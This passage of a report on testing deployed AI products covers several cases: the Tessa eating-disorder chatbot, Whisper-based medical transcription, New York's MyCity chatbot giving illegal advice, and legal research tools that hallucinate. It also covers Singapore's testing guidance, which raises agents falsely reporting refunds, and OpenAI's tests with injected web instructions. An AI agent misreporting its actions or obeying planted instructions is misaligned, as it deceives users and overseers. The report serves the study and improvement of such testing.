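The organisations had also received warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws says it came from Tessa's prewritten script, not from generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA itself reported a bad answer from the new feature. Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means.

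A log of the software version and the source of each reply should have settled both disputes. NEDA would also have seen from it that its chatbot was composing new text. Even without a log, NEDA could have asked the chatbot the same 20 questions every month and compared the answers with the approved script. Any reply outside the script, even a harmless one, would have shown that the product had changed. This check needs no expertise in AI, but someone has to suspect that a supplier might alter a finished product.

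This is grade three evidence. Researchers did test the whole Tessa chatbot with real users, but the version they tested no longer existed when Maxwell used it. Cass may also have tested its upgrade, perhaps on a wider range of customers. If so, those tests didn't stop the upgraded chatbot from giving dieting advice to the people Tessa was built for.

### A warning that did not reach the consulting room

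In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, for anyone to download. In the model card, OpenAI recommended against using Whisper in high-risk settings, where mistakes could seriously affect decisions about people. The company Nabla adapted Whisper for medical language and built a tool that transcribes and summarises doctors' conversations with patients. Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann reported for the Associated Press in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool.

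Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran it on thousands of short recordings and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for instance because they added violence or false details about people. Inventions were more common in recordings with long stretches without speech, which made Whisper less reliable for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses.

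Invented text in 1% of clips can affect far more than 1% of consultations. If a consultation were as long as 50 clips and each clip had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 39% of consultations would contain some (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This is an illustration, not an estimate for Nabla's product. The study tested Whisper alone on recordings that weren't medical consultations, whereas Nabla had adapted the model and required clinicians to review its notes.

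However, Nabla deleted the original audio, citing data safety. This protected patients' privacy but made the doctors' review less effective, because a doctor who doubted a sentence could not check it against the recording and had to rely on memory. A tester would have needed to examine the deletion and the review together, for example by planting errors in notes and measuring how many the doctors caught several hours later.

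Nabla told the Associated Press that it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. This implies it had done at least some work on errors, so the case is weak evidence of an untested product. It is better evidence that a warning in a model card doesn't control what builders do. Once people have downloaded a model, its provider can't cut off their access the way OpenAI cut off FoloToy's.

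Model improvements don't automatically reach every product. In March 2025 OpenAI released transcription models that it said made fewer errors than Whisper, but the release didn't change the copies of Whisper already in other companies' software.

### Wrong legal advice from City Hall

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow local rules. It used Microsoft's Azure AI services and drew on the city's web pages for businesses. The city called it a pilot, and a notice warned that it might sometimes give incorrect or harmful answers.

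In March 2024 Colin Lecher, a reporter for the news site The Markup, tried New York City's AI chatbot and described the results in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*. According to the chatbot, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city.

Lecher asked ordinary questions that had definite answers, and the failures didn't depend on a rare combination of settings. A few of the city employees who enforced the relevant laws could have written 100 questions in an afternoon and marked the replies. Such a test would have been much easier to design than one for a companion toy, because adults disagree about what a child should hear.

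But the wrong answers don't show whether the city skipped that kind of test, asked the wrong questions, or saw the errors and launched anyway. The case is therefore grade two at best.

Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, acknowledged that some answers were wrong but defended fixing such problems in real use. Public use can reveal problems that testing misses, since people ask questions that no test team would think of. But it is a poor way to check whether a chatbot states the rule on tips correctly, because a restaurant owner might act on a wrong answer and the waiters would lose money. The city added stronger warnings and kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down.

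### Why reported failures don't give a failure rate

Case reports can show how a gap produces harm by tracing a safeguard from the company that assumed it existed to the user who lacked it, as with Tessa's upgrade. Like the reports of database deletions, they don't show how often this happens, because successes and some failures go unreported. A doctor may never notice an invented sentence, and a person with an eating disorder may follow a chatbot's diet advice without complaining to anyone.

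A count of incidents can establish little, as an invented example shows. Suppose 36 out of 1,000 chatbots fail in a year, and journalists find half of the failures. Investigators then find out which makers had tested the whole product, and report eight failures among tested products and ten among untested ones. At least two very different situations could produce these numbers.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
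|---|---|---|
| Tested products | 800 | 500 |
| Failures among them | 16 (2%) | 16 (3.2%) |
| Untested products | 200 | 500 |
| Failures among them | 20 (10%) | 20 (4%) |

News reports would be identical whether tested products fail 80% less often than untested ones or only 20% less often, because journalists see the failures but not the number of products in each group.

Incident reporting is also uneven. A teddy bear that talks about sex is more likely to get press coverage than an accounting assistant that makes rounding errors, and a charity or a city government attracts more scrutiny than a small software firm. Investigators may also look harder for missing tests at a company whose product has already failed. These biases can make untested products seem more common among failures than they are. Failures that users can't see are less likely to be reported, which lowers the count of incidents.

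PIRG avoids part of the problem by buying toys and testing them whether or not anyone has complained. Two of the seven toys it tested in 2026 gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. Even if PIRG had chosen the seven at random, which it presumably didn't, the true share among all such toys could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

If Amazon tests every AI toy whose maker applies for approval, it will know how many it tested and how many failed. Publishing both numbers would give parents and legislators their first rough failure rate for a whole category of AI products, at least among the companies that chose to apply.

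## What outsiders and joint trials found by testing finished products

A tester who chooses the questions in advance and records every answer can work out how often a product fails, which nobody can do from news reports. PIRG has tested toys this way on a small scale, and researchers have tested software for lawyers more thoroughly.

### Three legal research tools

US lawyers do much of their research through LexisNexis and Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the two companies introduced three AI tools that look up legal documents before answering. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and both companies said looking up documents largely solved the problem. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). A Westlaw executive said the technique "dramatically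 reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to each tool in spring 2024. They registered the questions beforehand so they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 concerned law that varies by place or had changed, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases. The other 22 contained a mistake that the tool was meant to correct. One asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage, when she had joined it.

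The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Most incomplete answers were refusals or lacked the sources a lawyer would need. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
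| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | Over 17% | At least 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column, but mainly because it failed to answer many questions properly.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents, even though Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4. A law firm that judged Westlaw's tool by tests of the model would therefore have expected too many errors, but it would also have missed a fault that seems to come from how Westlaw combined the tool's parts. In many answers, the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first, added citations afterwards, and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. Each step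 is reasonable, but together they would hide the citation that could have warned the lawyer.

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could often suggest why an answer was wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. When a product shows some of its intermediate steps, it therefore reduces the problem Neumann and Singh warned about, that a black-box test can't locate a fault.

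### How the vendors replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on a collection of guides, templates and articles. It left out Westlaw's main AI tool. Thomson Reuters fairly objected that the researchers had used the wrong product for the task, but they had asked for the right one three times without getting access, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The company then gave them access. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reported that the main tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI, which made Thomson Reuters look worse than the first test had.

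Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate and that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly. He had a point, since LexisNexis had promised that its linked citations would be real, not that every answer would be right. But a real case that doesn't support the argument can also mislead a lawyer, and it is harder to spot than an invented one.

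According to TaxProf Blog, Thomson Reuters also maintained that its internal tests showed lower error rates. LLRX quotes a commentator who complains that neither company published its internal data. Without the data, customers can't tell whether the companies asked easier questions, counted fewer answers as errors, or had better results on the same kind of test.

Failure rates of 17% and 33% are enough to refute a claim that the problem had nearly disappeared. But the researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so these rates don't show how often the tools fail in everyday use.

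The results also became outdated quickly. The researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version later that month, before the study came out. The journal published the final article a year later.

### A newer test without the market leaders

In July 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested three other legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Human graders scored the answers without knowing which product had written which. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

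In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products were no more accurate than ChatGPT on average, but they scored 6 points higher for their sources. The test also found faults that have little to do with a model's knowledge of law. Two products returned nothing for a few questions because of technical problems, and one of them timed out when asked to compare the law in all 50 states.

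LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were absent from Vals AI's legal research benchmark, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Withdrawals can inflate the published average. If five products scored 78, 76, 74, 62 and 60, and the last two withdrew, the average would rise from 70 to 76. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

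Vendors who agree to a test help the testers connect to the product and use it as intended. Vals AI thus avoided the kind of dispute over testing the wrong product that delayed the Stanford study. But the two tests used different products, questions and scoring, so comparing their results can't show whether legal tools improved between 2024 and 2025.

The market leaders have since released new tools. LLRX describes how a US appeals court criticised a lawyer in April 2026 for a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. These errors resemble those Magesh and colleagues found in older tools, though we can't tell from one brief how common they are.

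*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that both companies now promote AI surveys of the law in all 50 states, with few technical details about how LexisNexis's version works. Vals AI included only one question of this kind, and every participant, including the lawyers, struggled with it.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that researchers publish tests of legal AI slowly while the products change fast, and that their studies measure different things. It also cites a test of citation checking in which newer models didn't always hallucinate less, so a law firm can't assume that an upgrade fixes an old problem. The difficulty isn't unique to law, and lawyers already have well-established ways to measure the reliability of software that searches large collections of documents for evidence.

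### Singapore's pilot and guidance

Singapore has tried to make tests of whole products more routine. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025, the government-backed AI Verify Foundation paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications. The pilot's report focuses on lessons about method. Participants rarely had suitable test data and needed both people and AI to create it. They also found that checking an application's final output might not be enough, and that examining its intermediate steps could help find the cause of a fault.

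The pilot shows that outside firms can test other companies' products before an accident makes it necessary. But the organisations volunteered, so their products probably aren't typical.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government-backed research body, has since published general advice for testers in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). It recommends that testers first work out what could go wrong in a particular product and how much harm it would do. They should then access the product as users do, with the same tools, filters and stored memory, but keep the test away from live systems.

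Applying this advice to the refund agent might well expose the double payment. The advice covers tools that may return unexpected results or become unavailable, so a careful tester would try a payment service that responds slowly or not at all, instead of a practice account that responds immediately.

Singapore AISI also advises testers to check both the steps an agent took and the outcome, and whether the agent did what it reported. An agent might write "I have refunded you" without sending any money, or send the money twice and report one refund. When an agent can reach a goal in several ways, checking the final state, such as the account balance, is better than requiring one order of steps.

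The guidance suggests two ways to decide whether a product passes. If a test finds even one failure that nobody should accept, such as paying a stranger, the builder would have to fix it and test again. For less serious faults, testers can compare the product with its previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. Vals AI used lawyers for its comparison, which gave customers a more useful standard than perfection but also made a product with many wrong answers look good.

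### Joint tests of agents, and a company's test of its own

In 2025, members of an international network of government AI safety institutes also jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They worked in several languages and gave the models simulated tools. The exercise showed more about agents than a chat test does, but it didn't test a product that anyone can buy, because the institutes supplied the harness and tools themselves.

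Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller exercise, which Singapore AISI cites as an example of work on realistic test environments. Joint exercises like these let institutes compare methods and share translation work. But they work best when every participant runs the same test, while testing a product requires the details specific to that product.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, from July 2025, is one of the few published examples of a company testing its own agent as a whole. OpenAI planted instructions on web pages and measured how often the agent ignored them. It also measured how often the agent asked the user to confirm before taking consequential steps, such as making a purchase.

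Both results depend on the browser, the instructions and the approval rules as well as the model. But the company chose its own tests and which results to publish.

### What testers need and what slows them down

Access was the first obstacle in the legal studies. Thomson Reuters gave the Stanford researchers access only after the first results had appeared. The researchers also had to paste every question into the legal tools' websites by hand. Vals AI had a direct connection to most products, but the vendors ended it after the test. When Vals AI found an error in one question late in the grading, it couldn't ask the question again and had to drop it.

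Testers can get useful results without seeing inside the model, as both legal studies did by asking questions and reading the answers. Inside access matters more when a tester wants to know why an answer changed. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing during their study but couldn't tell whether LexisNexis had altered its software or the model provider had updated the model.

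Realistic data is harder to obtain than a standard set of questions. A hospital can't simply hand over patients' records, and invented records may lack the mistakes and odd abbreviations that cause trouble. Singapore AISI suggests testers start with a small set of good examples, create variations, and have experts compare them with records of real use. It also advises testers to remove personal details early. Some sensitive products run only on the customer's own computers, so the tester may have to build a special connection before testing.

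Expert grading is expensive. The Stanford team graded 808 answers by hand, including GPT-4's, which would take about 400 hours at an assumed half hour each. A fourth person independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the first grader 85% of the time. Vals AI had at least two people grade each response, for about 2,000 gradings in all.

An AI judge would be faster than human review, but Singapore AISI warns that it can give different verdicts on the same answer and may share the biases of the product it is judging. It therefore recommends fixed rules wherever the right answer is clear. A rule can easily check whether a refund went through twice, for example, but a lawyer is still needed to judge whether a court case supports an argument.

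### Proposals for closing the gap

The main proposals differ in who would do the testing and which failures they aim to find.

| Proposal | Who would do the work | Has anyone tried it? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of how the parts fit together | Auditors, with help from suppliers | Yes, but mostly without independent auditors | Suppliers can refuse access |
| Audits that trace effects from part to part | Auditors with records from several companies | Mostly on paper | Builders would repeat much of the same work |
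| Safety duties for builders who add large capabilities | A small number of builders | On paper as a specific duty | Some of these builders may be small |
| Test reports for customers and insurers | Builders or testing firms | Yes, on a small scale | Results expire when the product changes |

**System integration audits.** Davis and colleagues want audits that focus on the connections between components, systems and people. They identify three qualities to check. Compatibility means the parts work together, so the refund agent's time limit would have to suit the payment company's speed. Completeness means nothing necessary is missing, such as the agent's ability to look up a certain category of order. Oversight means someone has clear authority to step in, for example to stop a large refund. Each quality appears in only about 7% to 10% of the 58 documents they reviewed.

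Some of those documents apply an existing method, so this proposal has some precedent, but most of the audits had no independent outside auditor. When researchers audited the hiring company Pymetrics, they examined only one product because they couldn't get access to other tools.

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and an auditor who also works for a competitor could do real damage. Davis and colleagues reply that medical device makers have similar secrets, yet regulators in a shared international audit programme get full access to the systems they audit. The comparison supports giving regulators such powers in AI, but it doesn't help an auditor hired by a small builder, because the model provider can still refuse access.

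An audit can be useful even without the model provider's help. The Argentine financial company Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. An auditor could have switched off the connection to Claude to test what happens when the model becomes unavailable.

**Audits of cascading effects.** Neumann and Singh would go further and trace how each component changes what the next one receives. In their employee support chatbot example, an auditor could record what each component passed on, then remove one component at a time to find where the system began treating ordinary stress as an emergency.

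This is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that it works across a chain of real companies. The Stanford team did a modest version of it within single products by comparing retrieved documents with answers. Extending it across companies would require them to keep compatible records and share them. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that publishing a product's internal safety instructions could help people attack it, and suggest controlled disclosure instead.

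The proposal could also waste a lot of effort. Thousands of builders use the same few models and popular connectors, so separate audits would retrace many of the same steps. A shared test of a common connector could avoid some of this, but it couldn't cover what happens when a builder adds its own data and permissions. For agents that choose their tools as they run, even a complete trace describes only one of many possible runs. Tracing therefore seems most worthwhile after a simpler test has found a serious failure and the builder needs to know its cause.

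Goemans and colleagues propose that the few builders who greatly extend a model's abilities could test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards, as the leading model providers do now. The proposal applies especially to products for coding, AI research or cybersecurity.

Limiting the duties to these builders would spare most, but not all, small companies the cost. Building a better harness costs far less than training a model, and Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that people with few resources have built effective harnesses. A start-up with five employees could therefore face the same kind of tests as Google. A law that exempted small companies would leave out some of the builders the proposal is meant to reach.

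Another problem is that someone has to measure how much a builder has added before anyone knows whether the duty applies. Goemans and colleagues accept that finding the relevant companies among so many is hard, and call for better ways to measure how much builders add. They suggest that model providers watch public test rankings and software sites for new techniques. This could catch a builder who advertises a breakthrough, but not one who keeps it private.

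Critics might say that such duties are premature because the underlying model still limits what any harness can do. Goemans and colleagues answer that the duties would complement tests of models, and that governments would be unprepared if they waited until those tests had clearly failed. Their argument is a good reason to develop the measurements now, but a weaker one for imposing the duties before the measurements exist.

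A builder could test its product once and give the results to everyone who buys or insures it. At present, large customers may run their own tests and keep the results private. The law firm Paul Weiss, which had annual revenue of more than $2 billion, evaluated the legal AI product Harvey without publishing its findings. Magesh and colleagues worry that only rich organisations will be able to find out how well such products work.

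Customers would spend much less if they shared the cost of a single test. Suppose a product has 500 customers and a full test costs $50,000. If every customer ran the test, they would spend $25 million in total. If the builder ran it once and passed on the cost, each customer would pay $100. A small builder with ten customers would have to charge each of them $5,000, which some would refuse to pay. Small builders would therefore benefit most from shared test sets and cheap practice services, which trade associations or governments could provide.

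An insurer has a stronger reason than most customers to read a product's test report, since it will pay if the product fails. It could charge less for a well-tested agent or refuse to cover an untested one. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has combined standards, audits and insurance for agents since 2025. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and nobody yet has reliable failure rates for most kinds of AI product. Until those rates exist, an insurer may have to rely on the test report more than it would like.

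A builder that writes its own report can also choose tests on which its product does well. Magesh and colleagues point out that vendors' audits of facial recognition and hiring software missed serious problems. They prefer independent tests like those that NIST, the US standards agency, runs for facial recognition. Independence would matter less if the builder published its questions and grading rules, because customers could then repeat part of the test.

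The hardest objection is that any report soon describes an old version of the product. In the same example, repeating the full test every month would cost $600,000 a year. A cheaper approach is to keep a fixed set of tests, often called a regression set, and rerun it after every change. Singapore AISI recommends building one before release and deciding in advance which changes should trigger a closer look. If each rerun cost $1,000, monthly reruns would add $12,000 a year.

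A regression set mostly catches faults that someone has already thought of. If the payment company added a new kind of refund, the old tests could all pass even if the new refund was issued twice. The builder would need a new test for that change, and the payment company would have to tell the builder about it first.
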